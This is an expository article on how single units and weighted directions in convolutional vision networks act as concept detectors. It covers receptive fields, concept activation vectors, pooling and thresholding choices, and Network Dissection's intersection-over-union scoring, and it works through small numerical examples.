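# Single units and directions as concept detectors in convolutional vision networks

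## Convolutional layers, units and activation vectors

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn an image into an answer, such as the name of the main object in a photograph. Each layer of the network computes a new grid of numbers from the one it receives, and the last layer gives the answer. Engineers already used such networks for character recognition in the 1990s. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, trace their popularity to 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat the state of the art in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

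Training corrects a network based only on its final output, and nobody specifies what the numbers in the middle layers should represent. But researchers who inspected those numbers between 2013 and 2020 repeatedly found some that rise when the picture contains a recognisable thing, such as a dog's head, an airplane or a patch of stripes. They began to call these numbers detectors.

AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer turns a photograph into a 13 × 13 grid with 256 numbers at each position. How the network computes these numbers determines in what sense one of them, or a weighted mixture of them, can detect dogs.

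### How a layer computes its numbers

A convolutional layer works with small blocks of weights called kernels. Dumoulin and Visin describe the operation as a sliding window: lay the kernel over one corner of the input, multiply each weight by the number underneath it, add up the products, write down the sum, then move the kernel along and repeat. (In signal processing this is strictly a cross-correlation, and a true convolution flips the kernel first. Since the network learns its kernels anyway, the difference doesn't matter.)

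A 3 × 3 image in which every row is 0, 0, 9 is dark on the left and bright on the right. A 2 × 2 kernel with −1 in each cell of its left column and +1 in each cell of its right column fits on this image in four places. The weighted sum is 0 in the two left-hand places and 18 in the two right-hand places. The output is large exactly where dark turns to bright, so this kernel is a very small edge detector.

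Real inputs also have depth. A colour photograph has three channels, one each for red, green and blue, so the kernel needs a slice of weights for every channel, and the sum runs over all the slices. For kernel number k, with weights w and a constant b (the bias), the output at row i and column j is

z_k(i, j) = b_k + Σ_c Σ_u Σ_v w_k(c, u, v) · x(c, i + u, j + v)

where x is the input, c counts its channels, and u and v count the rows and columns of the kernel. A layer has many kernels. Each one produces its own grid of outputs, and each of these grids is one channel of the input to the next layer.

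Most of these networks then apply the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero: a = max(0, z). The result, a, is the activation. (ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit", but it is a function, not one of the units discussed below.) If the rows of the small image had read 9, 0, 0, the kernel would have given −18 on the left, and the ReLU would have turned that into 0. This channel therefore doesn't register an edge from bright to dark, and the layer needs a second kernel to detect one. Without a nonlinear step such as the ReLU between them, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation.

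With input width i, kernel width k, a border of p zeros on each side and steps of s cells (the stride), the output width is ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel on a 5 × 5 input, with a border of one zero and a stride of two, gives a 3 × 3 output. Strides greater than one shrink the grids through the network, as do pooling layers, which keep only the maximum or the average of each small neighbourhood.

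*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) attributes the efficiency of this design to two properties: each output depends only on a local patch of the input, and each kernel uses the same weights at every location. In AlexNet's first layer, sharing weights reduces the number of parameters from more than 100 million to 34,944. The layer has 96 kernels, each with 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and a bias, and applies them at 55 × 55 positions to produce 290,400 outputs. Without sharing, each output would need its own 364 parameters.

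Because the weights are the same at every position, channel 17 measures the same thing in the top left corner of the image as in the bottom right. If a dog moves across the picture, the response moves with it, apart from some effects of strides and borders. So it makes sense to ask what a whole channel detects. A whole channel, applied at every position, is usually called a unit.

### How much of the image one activation depends on

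The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a rule for calculating its width backwards, layer by layer. If an activation depends on r cells of the output of a layer with kernel width k and stride s, it depends on s · r + (k − s) cells of that layer's input. Two layers of 3 × 3 kernels with stride 1 give a field 5 pixels wide. If the first of them has stride 2, the field is 7 pixels wide. They computed final fields of 195 pixels for AlexNet and, for two later and deeper networks, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 field is wider than the 224-pixel images that such networks usually take as input.

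These figures are upper limits, and they overstate the influence of pixels near the edge of the field. In a one-dimensional network of four layers with kernels two cells wide, five input pixels can reach a given output, but the middle pixel reaches it by six paths and each outermost pixel by only one. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. They proved that in simple linear networks the influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly, so deeper networks use a smaller share of their theoretical field. The proof needs assumptions that trained networks break, but their simulations with random weights and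 ReLUs produced close to the same shape.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured this directly in trained networks. They compared two AlexNet networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. For each unit, they took the images with the highest activations, covered one small square at a time at about 5,000 places per image, and recorded which coverings changed the activation. The widths below are in pixels.

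| Layer | Units | Positions | Theoretical field | Measured, Places | Measured, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

By the last row, a unit responds mainly to a patch about 70 pixels across, roughly a seventh of the area that could affect it. A patch that size can contain a dog's head in many photographs, but a high activation there gives limited information about the rest of the scene.

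### Two ways to slice the activation tensor

The activation tensor of a layer is the stack of all its channels' grids, a box of numbers H positions high, W positions wide and K channels deep. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, it measures 13 × 13 × 256 and holds 43,264 numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) depicts it as a cube that one can cut in different ways.

An activation map is the slice of the tensor for one channel across all positions. Its 169 numbers show where in the image one unit responds, and how strongly. An activation vector is the slice for one position across all channels, and its 256 numbers give every unit's response at that place in the image. The same tensor can therefore be read as 256 maps or 169 vectors. A map for a floppy-ear unit shows where the ears are, but not what else the layer registers there. An activation vector combines the effects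 of many things, which makes them hard to tell apart.

The word "neuron" is ambiguous because it can mean either a whole channel or a channel at a single position. AlexNet's first layer has 96 neurons in the first sense and 290,400 in the second. *Conv Nets* (colah, 2014) uses the single-position sense when it describes a convolutional network as using many identical copies of the same neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a later essay co-written by Chris Olah, who blogs as colah, uses "neuron" for the whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses both senses. Its notation defines a neuron as one channel at one position, but it also applies the word to "layer mixed4a, unit 11", which is a channel. Context usually shows which sense is meant. If an author counts neurons in the hundreds per layer, they are whole channels.

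### Directions

An activation vector can be read along a direction instead of one coordinate at a time. A direction is a list of K weights, one for each channel of the layer. Its value at a given position is the sum of each channel's activation there multiplied by that channel's weight, which is the inner product v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v_K a_K.

Suppose a layer has three channels and the activation vector at some position is (2, 0, 5). The direction (0, 0, 1) gives 5, the activation of the third unit. The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives 1.2 + 4 = 5.2, a blend of the first and third, and (1, 0, −1) gives 2 − 5 = −3. So a unit is a special case of a direction, with weight 1 on one channel and 0 on the others. *Zoom In* likewise defines an individual neuron in its glossary as a "basis direction" of the space that the layer's activations span.

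After a ReLU, a unit's activation cannot be negative, but a direction's value can be, because some of its weights may be negative. With a direction, a unit's activation can therefore count as evidence against a concept as well as for it.

Applying the same weights at every position gives a direction its own activation map, as if it were another channel in the layer. The fifth layer of AlexNet has only 256 units but infinitely many directions. Most of those directions presumably mean nothing to people, but some combinations of units do make sense. *Feature Visualization* describes one unit that responds to mosaics and another that responds to black-and-white images. An image optimized to increase the sum of their activations looks like a black-and-white mosaic.

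### What researchers mean by a "concept"

"Dog" sounds clear enough until an experiment needs something to compare the activations with. In practice a concept has taken one of three forms.

A concept can be defined by a set of labelled pixels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a collection called Broden from several existing datasets in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The labels for textures and scenes apply only to whole images. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, much the same team (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a neural network that assigns labels to pixels, and compared units with 1,825 concepts it marked. In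 that study, "tree" means whatever the model labels as tree, including anything it labels by mistake.

A concept can also be defined by a set of example images and a second set of images that lack it. This takes much less labour, since nobody has to draw outlines, but it defines the concept less precisely. If all the dog pictures show grass, then grass is part of the concept for the purposes of the experiment.

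A concept can also be a phrase. Zhou and colleagues showed paid workers the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit and asked them to write down the common theme in their own words. The answers could differ in kind, such as "car", "blue" and "vertical lines".

The form matters because the same unit can get different names. For one unit in the fourth layer of the Places network, a human annotator wrote "horizontal lines", while the automatic comparison with Broden produced "crosswalk". Both names are reasonable, but only the first suggests that the unit would respond to a picture of window blinds. There may also be no good word for what a unit detects. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mentions several floppy-ear units in one network that seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are, which their shared name doesn't capture.

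### Three separate questions

When someone claims that a unit or a direction is a dog detector, the claim bundles together three things that need different evidence.

A few striking examples can mislead people about what a detector responds to. Unit 143 in the layer mixed4a of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet, a network from Google) looks at first like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads, because an image optimised to activate it contains eyes and fur. When the optimisation had to produce several different images, some had no eyes. The unit responds mostly to fur texture, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon of about the right colour and texture.

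How well a unit's name fits is a matter of degree. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 got the name "airplane", although the network had learned only scene categories such as "airfield" and "runway". On ImageNet photographs, a simple cut-off on the unit's highest activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. That is impressive for one channel out of 512, but well short of what most people would expect from an airplane detector. Olah and colleagues admit that researchers lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that correlates strongly with an object. Some units, which they call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things, so no single name fits them. Many of the best-known examples also come from InceptionV1, which *The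 Building Blocks of Interpretability* chose because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so they may not be typical of other networks.

The last question is whether the network uses what the detector finds. Activations alone can't settle this, because a unit could detect airplanes perfectly while later layers gave its output almost no weight. Researchers have to intervene in the network and see what changes. In 2020, Bau and colleagues did this by forcing chosen units to output zero. When they silenced four of the 512 units, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. They had matched those four units with snow, mountains, houses and trees.

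## From a unit or a direction to a detector's output

A unit or a direction gives one number at each position of the grid. A detector turns those numbers into a score for the whole image, a yes-or-no answer, or an outline of where the concept is. The steps are simple arithmetic, but they involve choices that papers often mention only briefly. These choices can change which images score highest for the same direction.

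A layer with a 2 × 2 grid and three channels illustrates this. Positions 1 and 2 form the top row, and positions 3 and 4 the bottom row. In this example, channel 1 responds to fur, channel 2 to floppy ears and channel 3 to something irrelevant. Unit 1 is the direction (1, 0, 0). The direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2 weights fur and ears equally, and dividing by √2 makes its length 1.

| Position | Activation vector | Unit 1 | Projection on u | Cosine with u |
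| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (4, 0, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.69 |
| 2 | (3, 3, 0) | 3 | 4.24 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 4, 1) | 0 | 2.83 | 0.69 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

Unit 1's activation is highest at position 1, which has fur but no ears. The projection on u is highest at position 2, which has both.

### Which layer, and which side of the ReLU

The choice of layer fixes the grid size and how much of the image each activation vector can depend on. It also affects which concepts a direction can pick out. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction perpendicular to a boundary that separates a layer's activations on images of a concept from its activations on other images. When they tested such boundaries in each layer, they found that colours were easy to separate throughout the network,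 while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the later layers.

A direction in one layer generally has no exact counterpart in the next. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether adding the CAV for "striped" to one layer's activations has the same effect as adding a later layer's own "striped" CAV there. They proved that the two effects can match for every image only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a possible term that repeats with the CAV as its period, which they think a network is unlikely to contain. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the effects still differed after they adjusted the later vector to make them as similar as possible, although ordinary CAVs matched better than random vectors. The boundaries for "striped" were over 96% accurate in every layer they tested, so high accuracy doesn't identify one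 layer as the right one. They guess that different layers represent different components of the same concept.

A researcher can read the activations before or after the ReLU. The choice doesn't affect the mask for a unit with a positive threshold, because the ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, but it can change what a direction detects. For example, suppose a direction gives a weight of 1 to each of two channels: the earlier edge kernel, which gives 18 where dark turns to bright, and a copy with all its signs reversed. Before the ReLU, the weighted sum is 0 at every edge. After the ReLU, it is 18 both where dark turns to bright and where bright turns to dark, so the same weights detect both kinds of edge.

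The cancellation occurs because every channel is a linear function of the layer's input (plus a constant) before the ReLU. A weighted sum of channels therefore equals the output of a single kernel, which is the same weighted sum of the layer's kernels. A direction before the ReLU is another unit the layer could have had. After the ReLU, a direction can respond to patterns that no single kernel in the layer could detect.

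Most work uses activations taken after the ReLU, including *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) and *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025). Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also noticed that this choice affects the weights of CAVs. When CAVs were trained on activations from before the ReLU, their weights roughly followed a bell curve. The weights of CAVs trained on activations from after the ReLU followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails.

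### Projection is a 1 × 1 convolution

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, write x_p for the activation vector at position p. Its projection on u is

z_p = u · x_p

and at position 1 this is (1 × 4 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1)/√2 = 2.83. They call a direction with this role a decoding direction, since it extracts information about a concept from the activations.

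A convolution with a 1 × 1 kernel does the same thing. Such a kernel covers a single position, so the sums over the kernel's rows and columns drop out of the usual formula and only the sum over channels is left:

z(i, j) = −b + Σ_c u_c · x(c, i, j)

The K weights of the kernel are the direction, and its bias is −b. A researcher could therefore add a direction to a trained network as one more channel without changing the rest of the network. In AlexNet's fifth layer, that takes 256 weights and a bias. Doumanoglou and colleagues stack many directions as the columns of a matrix, which amounts to a 1 × 1 convolutional layer.

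The equivalence also means that the new channel depends on the same pixels as the units it combines. Mixing 256 units can make the detector more selective at a position, but it can't add information from outside their receptive field.

### From projection to mask

The raw projection has no natural cut-off, so a detector usually subtracts a bias b from it. Doumanoglou and colleagues then apply the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and equals ½ at t = 0. With b = 3, the direction u gives 0.46, 0.78, 0.46 and 0.17 at the four positions. Only position 2 scores above ½, because it is the only one where the projection is above 3. For a yes-or-no answer, the bias therefore serves as the threshold on the projection.

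The same threshold of 3 on unit 1 selects positions 1 and 2, so the unit's mask includes the patch of fur without ears that u's mask leaves out. Position 2 has an activation of exactly 3, so it is included only if a value equal to the threshold counts as a detection. Bau and colleagues count it, while Fong and Vedaldi require a value strictly above the threshold. With real activations the difference seldom matters, except at a threshold of zero. After a ReLU, many activations are exactly zero, and "zero or more" would select the entire image.

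(Neither study used a round number like 3. Both gave each unit its own threshold, which its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.)

To compare the mask with a hand-drawn outline, a researcher also has to enlarge the coarse grid to the size of the picture. Bau and colleagues enlarged the map by bilinear interpolation and then applied the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi reversed the order when they scored units, to make the comparison with their combinations of units more even. On the top row of the example, u gives 2.83 at position 1 and 4.24 at position 2. Interpolating and then cutting at 3 extends the mask 88% of the way from position 2 towards position 1. Thresholding first turns the two values into 0 and 1, and if the interpolated values are then cut at one half, the mask extends only 50% of the way. The two orders produce different outlines from the same unit, direction and threshold,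 so any score for how well the outlines fit would differ too.

### Averages and maxima

To produce a single score per image, the detector has to pool its map, commonly by taking the mean or the maximum. Unit 1 has a mean of 2 and a maximum of 4, and u has a mean of 2.83 and a maximum of 4.24.

Averaging and projection can happen in either order, because both are linear. For N positions,

u · (1/N Σ_p x_p) = 1/N Σ_p (u · x_p)

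The average of the four activation vectors is (2, 2, 0.5), and its projection onto u is 4/√2 = 2.83, which equals the mean of the map. Software can therefore store one averaged vector per image and compute the mean score of any direction later.

With maximum pooling, the order of pooling and projection matters. Taking the maximum of each channel first gives the vector (4, 4, 1), whose projection on u is 5.66. No position in the image has a projection that high. The result combines the fur at position 1 with the ears at position 3, so an image with a fur coat in one corner and a floppy-eared toy in another could score higher than an image of a dog. With negative weights, pooling first can instead make the score too low. The direction (1, −1, 0) has the map 4, 0, −4, 0 and a maximum of 4, but its projection of (4, 4, 1) is 0. For a single unit, both orders give the same result. A paper that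 combines maximum pooling with directions needs to state which step came first.

The choice between mean and maximum can also reverse the ranking of two images. A second image with (2.5, 2.5, 0) at all four positions has a map for u that is 3.54 everywhere. It scores higher than the original image under the mean (3.54 to 2.83) but lower under the maximum (3.54 to 4.24). The maximum depends only on the strongest response, however small its area, while the mean also depends on how much of the picture the concept fills.

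*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) shows how much information averaging can remove. Many classifiers end by averaging each channel over the grid and applying one linear layer, which holds a direction and a bias for each class. Karjauv instead applied each class's direction and bias at every position. This gives a map of scores for each class, and the average of each map is exactly the score the network normally computes.

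ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs on which standard classifiers do badly. A ResNet-50 chose the correct class for only 7.2% of them, but the correct class came first in at least one cell of the grid for 38.9%. Part of that gap arises because a grid with dozens of cells has dozens of chances to be right. When Karjauv blanked out the object in ordinary ImageNet photographs, at least one background cell still gave the object's class in 28.7% of cases. But averaging does dilute a strong response in a single cell. If one cell of a 7 × 7 grid has a projection of 10 and the other 48 have 0, the mean is about 0.2.

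Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect maximum pooling to make a detector less sensitive to an object's size and position, but they did not test this. However, with maximum pooling, a single anomalous activation is enough to produce a high score.

### Cosine similarity

Some studies use the cosine similarity instead of the projection, which means dividing the projection by the lengths of both vectors. Kim and colleagues sorted images by their cosine similarity to a CAV to check what the CAV had captured. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

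In the example, the cosines with u are 0.69, 1, 0.69 and 1. Position 4 has the lowest projection because its vector, (1, 1, 0), is short, but it ties for the highest cosine because that vector points exactly along u. The cosine measures how closely a vector's direction matches that of u and ignores the vector's length. Position 1 has a lower cosine because part of its activation is in channel 3 and because it has fur without ears.

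The cosine can give weak activations a high score, which helps when they come from a real but faint object, such as a dog in fog, but can rank noise at the top of the list. The layers that follow compute weighted sums of the activations, so a weak pattern normally has a weak effect on them, and the projection is closer to what the network can use.

The cosine doesn't commute with averaging either. The mean of the four cosines is 0.84, but the cosine between u and the averaged vector (2, 2, 0.5) is 0.98. The second value is higher because fur alone at one position and ears alone at another average to something close to the ideal mixture.

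### Directions in three different spaces

"A direction in layer 5" can refer to vectors of different lengths, depending on what the researcher did with the grid.

A direction defined over the channels at one position has K weights, one per channel, and applying it at every position produces a map. This definition matches the 1 × 1 convolution.

With spatially averaged channels, a direction also has K weights, but it produces only one number per image. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) averaged each channel over the grid, computed the inner product with a direction, and ranked the images by the result to find the five highest-scoring ones. Because averaging commutes with projection, the same weights can be applied at each position to produce a map. A threshold that suits the averages will usually be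 wrong for the map, and vice versa, because averages vary less than single activations do. With a cut-off of 3, for example, the averaged example image fails (2.83), although position 2 passes (4.24).

The original CAVs are directions in a third space. Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer's activations into one vector with a separate entry for each channel at each position. For a layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels, a direction has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 weights instead of 512. The detector can therefore weight the same channel differently at different positions.

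The small example flattens to twelve numbers. A direction with weights (1, 1, 0) at both positions of the top row and zeros in the bottom row gives an output of 4 + 6 = 10. Swapping the two rows of the grid lowers the output to 4 + 2 = 6, although the image still contains the same patches. If the weights are (1, 1, 0) at all four positions, the output is 16 before and after the swap.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give the general version of this. If the weight v(c, h, w) is the same number α_c at every position, then

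v · z = Σ_c α_c Σ_h,w z(c, h, w)

where z is the flattened layer, and the output equals a projection of the summed channels. Averaging in place of summing only changes the scale. So the directions on averaged channels are those flattened directions that ignore position.

To check whether a flattened CAV depends on position, Nicolson and colleagues fold its weights back into the grid and compute the length of the weight vector at each position. For the top-row direction above, these lengths are 1.41, 1.41, 0 and 0. They tested the method by training CAVs on images in which the concept appeared only on one side, only at the edges, or only in the middle, and the weights concentrated in the matching places. When the concept could appear anywhere, the lengths averaged over many training runs were even across the grid, though a single CAV could still favour some positions by chance.

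Dependence on position can be useful. In photographs of skin lesions, dark corners are a property of the image frame, and Nicolson and colleagues note that a CAV for them should depend on position, while a CAV for rulers should not. For most objects, though, position dependence is a drawback, because the CAV needs enough examples to learn the concept separately in each part of the image.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared flattened CAVs with CAVs that had one weight per channel, on a ResNet-50, using 148 object concepts and 50 positive and 50 negative images. Using one weight per channel raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8%. On test images whose backgrounds they had replaced with random ones, it raised accuracy from 55.1% to 57.1%, where guessing gives 50%. These gains are small, but the detector is also far smaller. For directions trained to match the outlines of objects, the gain was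 larger, from 63.3% to 72.8% on unaltered images. The low scores on changed backgrounds suggest that position is a minor problem for CAVs compared with their reliance on backgrounds.

Using one weight per channel doesn't remove all information about position either. Flattened CAVs for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a cue for sky. CAVs with one weight per channel did this less, but still did it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the zeros around the border of each grid affect activations near the edges, which would let a network encode position in the image. The activation vectors themselves would then carry information about position, and any direction could pick it up.

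### Weights that are not a direction

*Net2Vec* contains two kinds of weight vector, and only one of them is a direction in any of these spaces. For deciding whether an image contains a concept, Fong and Vedaldi learn K weights and a bias on spatially averaged channels, as described above. For outlining the concept, they first replace every activation by 1 if it exceeds its unit's threshold and by 0 if it doesn't. The weights act on those zeros and ones:

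M = σ(Σ_k w_k · [A_k > T_k])

where A_k is the activation of unit k, T_k is its threshold, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds. There is no bias, and the mask is the region where M exceeds ½, which means that the weighted sum is above zero.

Suppose every channel in the example has a threshold of 2.5. The four vectors become (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Activations of 3 and 4 both become 1, and all the activations at position 4 become 0. With a cut-off at zero, no set of weights can select position 2 alone. Selecting position 2 requires w₁ + w₂ to be positive, so at least one of w₁ and w₂ must be positive, and then position 1 or position 3 is selected too. The direction u with a bias of 3 does select position 2 alone, because it uses the strengths of the activations and has a cut-off above zero.

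The segmentation weights in *Net2Vec* describe which units tend to be strongly active together on a concept. Their inner product with raw activations is a different quantity, and Fong and Vedaldi did not train the weights to make it meaningful. This difference matters when researchers compare methods. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, for instance, describe *Net2Vec* as learning concept activation vectors (CAVs) by matching maps with outlines, which leaves the difference out.

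### What sign, scale, bias and origin change

Reversing the sign of a direction reverses the ranking of images by mean projection, but not necessarily the ranking by maximum. The map of −u is −2.83, −4.24, −2.83, −1.41, so its maximum is at position 4, where u was weakest. For a single unit after a ReLU, a reversed sign is nearly useless, because all the positions where the unit is off share the maximum value of zero.

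The sign is more informative when a direction contrasts two concepts. Kim and colleagues train relative CAVs, for example between dotted and striped images, and use the projection to measure which of the two an image is closer to. The direction (1, −1, 0) similarly contrasts fur with ears. It gives 4 at position 1 and −4 at position 3. It gives 0 at both positions 2 and 4, although one has a lot of both fur and ears and the other has little of either. A value near zero on a contrast direction therefore doesn't show whether the concepts are present.

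Multiplying a direction by a positive number leaves every ranking and cosine unchanged, but it can change which projections exceed a fixed threshold. Without the division by √2, the map of u would be 4, 6, 4, 2, and a threshold of 3 would select three positions instead of one. Rescaling the direction therefore requires rescaling the bias too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues divide both by the length of the direction, which keeps the decision boundary in place. They discard the length because their training images were perfectly separable. In that case the best-fitting weights grow without limit, so the length mainly reflects when training stopped.

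Under a sigmoid, the length of u also affects how confident the output looks. Doubling both u and b leaves the mask unchanged but raises the output at position 2 from 0.78 to 0.92.

The scales of the channels also matter. If fur activations in a layer typically reach 50 and ear activations only 5, a direction with equal weights on both is mostly a fur detector. This is one reason to give each unit its own threshold before comparing units, as Bau and colleagues did.

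Subtracting a bias shifts all projections by the same amount, so it can't change a ranking by the mean or the maximum. It can change the ranking if a nonlinear step comes between the bias and the pooling. For example, suppose we subtract 3.5 from the maps of the two images compared above and then apply a ReLU. The original image's map is then 0.74 at one position and zero elsewhere, with a mean of 0.19, while the uniform image's map is 0.04 everywhere. The original image now ranks higher by the mean, whereas the uniform image did before.

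A bias also makes maps easier to read. All four projections on u are positive, so a map coloured by sign would show a uniform block. When a flattened detector adds up contributions from the whole grid, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues divide its bias equally among the positions. A total bias of −8 takes 2 from each of the four projections and leaves 0.83, 2.24, 0.83 and −0.59. These sum to 3.31, which is the detector's output for the image, and the sign now shows which positions count for the concept and which against it. (If the score is a mean, each position needs the full bias instead, as in Karjauv's maps.)

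They also mention the option of subtracting the average activations over a background set of images, which moves the origin of the space. Doumanoglou and colleagues include such an offset in their model of a layer, where each activation vector is the sum of concept signals, unrelated variation, and a vector c that is the same for all images and positions. This vector adds u · c to every projection, and a suitable bias cancels that term.

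A bias cannot do the same for the cosine, because shifting the origin changes the angles between vectors. If the origin moves to the example's mean vector, (2, 2, 0.5), the activation vectors become (2, −2, 0.5), (1, 1, −0.5), (−2, 2, 0.5) and (−1, −1, −0.5). Their projections on u are 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41, each 2.83 less than before, so their order is unchanged. Their cosines with u are 0, 0.94, 0 and −0.94, so position 4, which tied for first before the shift, now comes last.

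## Matching single units to named concepts

The fur unit in the worked example was already named, but in a trained network nobody knows in advance what the 256 units of a layer detect. Judging each one from its top images takes a lot of human labour, so Network Dissection automates the naming. Bau and colleagues treat each unit as if it outlined a single concept, score its outlines against more than a thousand concepts, and name the unit after the one that fits best.

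### The procedure

The probe dataset is Broden, which has about 60,000 images with labels in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

A program labelled the colours by giving each pixel one of eleven common colour names. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and kept only concepts with at least 10 images. They report a total of 1,197 concepts, but the rows add up to more, presumably because some words appear in more than one category.

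The program first runs every image through the network and records each unit's activation map. For unit k, it collects the values from all positions in all images and finds the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of them exceed:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

AlexNet's fifth layer has 169 positions per image, so a unit exceeds its threshold at an average of 0.85 of them. Typically, it exceeds the threshold at several positions in some images and at none in many others.

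Bilinear interpolation then enlarges each map, with each grid position lined up with the centre of its receptive field. The mask M_k covers every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T_k. For each concept c, the program compares this mask with the labelled mask L_c by computing the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars count pixels, and the sums run over the images x.

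In the 2 × 2 example with a threshold of 3, the mask of unit 1 covers positions 1 and 2, and the mask of the direction u covers only position 2. Suppose that a dog covers positions 2 and 4. Both masks overlap the dog only at position 2. Unit 1's mask and the dog together cover three positions, so the unit's IoU is 1/3. The direction's mask and the dog together cover two, so the direction's IoU is 1/2. The unit scores lower because its mask also covers the fur at position 1, outside the dog.

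The IoU adds up the shared positions and the covered positions across all images before dividing. If a second image contains no dog but unit 1 exceeds its threshold at one position there, the totals become one shared position out of four covered, and the IoU falls to 1/4. Averaging the two images' separate scores, 1/3 and 0, would give 1/6 instead. Images with large dogs or large masks therefore have more influence on the score. An image counts only if it has at least one label from the concept's category. A photograph with no labelled parts is excluded when scoring a "paw" unit, since it may contain paws that nobody marked.

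A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it is named only for the one with the highest IoU. A layer's number of unique detectors is the number of different concepts its units are named for, so ten units named "dog" add one to the count. The map doesn't have to come from a single unit, so researchers can also use the procedure to name other directions.

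### How much an IoU of 0.04 shows

An IoU of 0.04 looks very low, since a perfect outline has an IoU of 1. Suppose a unit's mask, which marks its strongest responses, covers the same total area across the dataset as the dog pixels. At an IoU of 0.04, 7.7% of the mask lies on dogs, and the mask covers 7.7% of the dog pixels.

This is still far above chance. If the two areas each made up 0.5% of all pixels and were unrelated, their IoU would be about 0.0025. With areas of that size, a unit at the cut-off is about 15 times as likely to exceed its threshold on a dog pixel as on an average pixel. So one can say that the unit's strongest activations are associated with dogs and that no other concept in Broden gives a higher IoU, but not that a strong activation usually means there is a dog, or that a dog usually produces a strong activation.

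The cut-off is also harder to reach for some concepts than for others, because the mask covers only about 0.5% of the pixels. If sky covered 20% of them, a unit that responded strongly to sky and nothing else would have an IoU of 0.5/20 = 0.025 and would fail. A concept that covers 0.01% of the pixels can't pass either, since even a mask that includes all of it scores at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. (Both figures assume that the mask takes up its usual share of the images that count for the concept.)

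Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking, so 0.04 works well enough for that. Some units score far above the cut-off. In a longer paper by the same team, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found units for buses and airplanes with an IoU above 0.25 in two deeper networks, ResNet and DenseNet. If the two regions being compared have equal areas, this means at least 40% of each overlaps the other.

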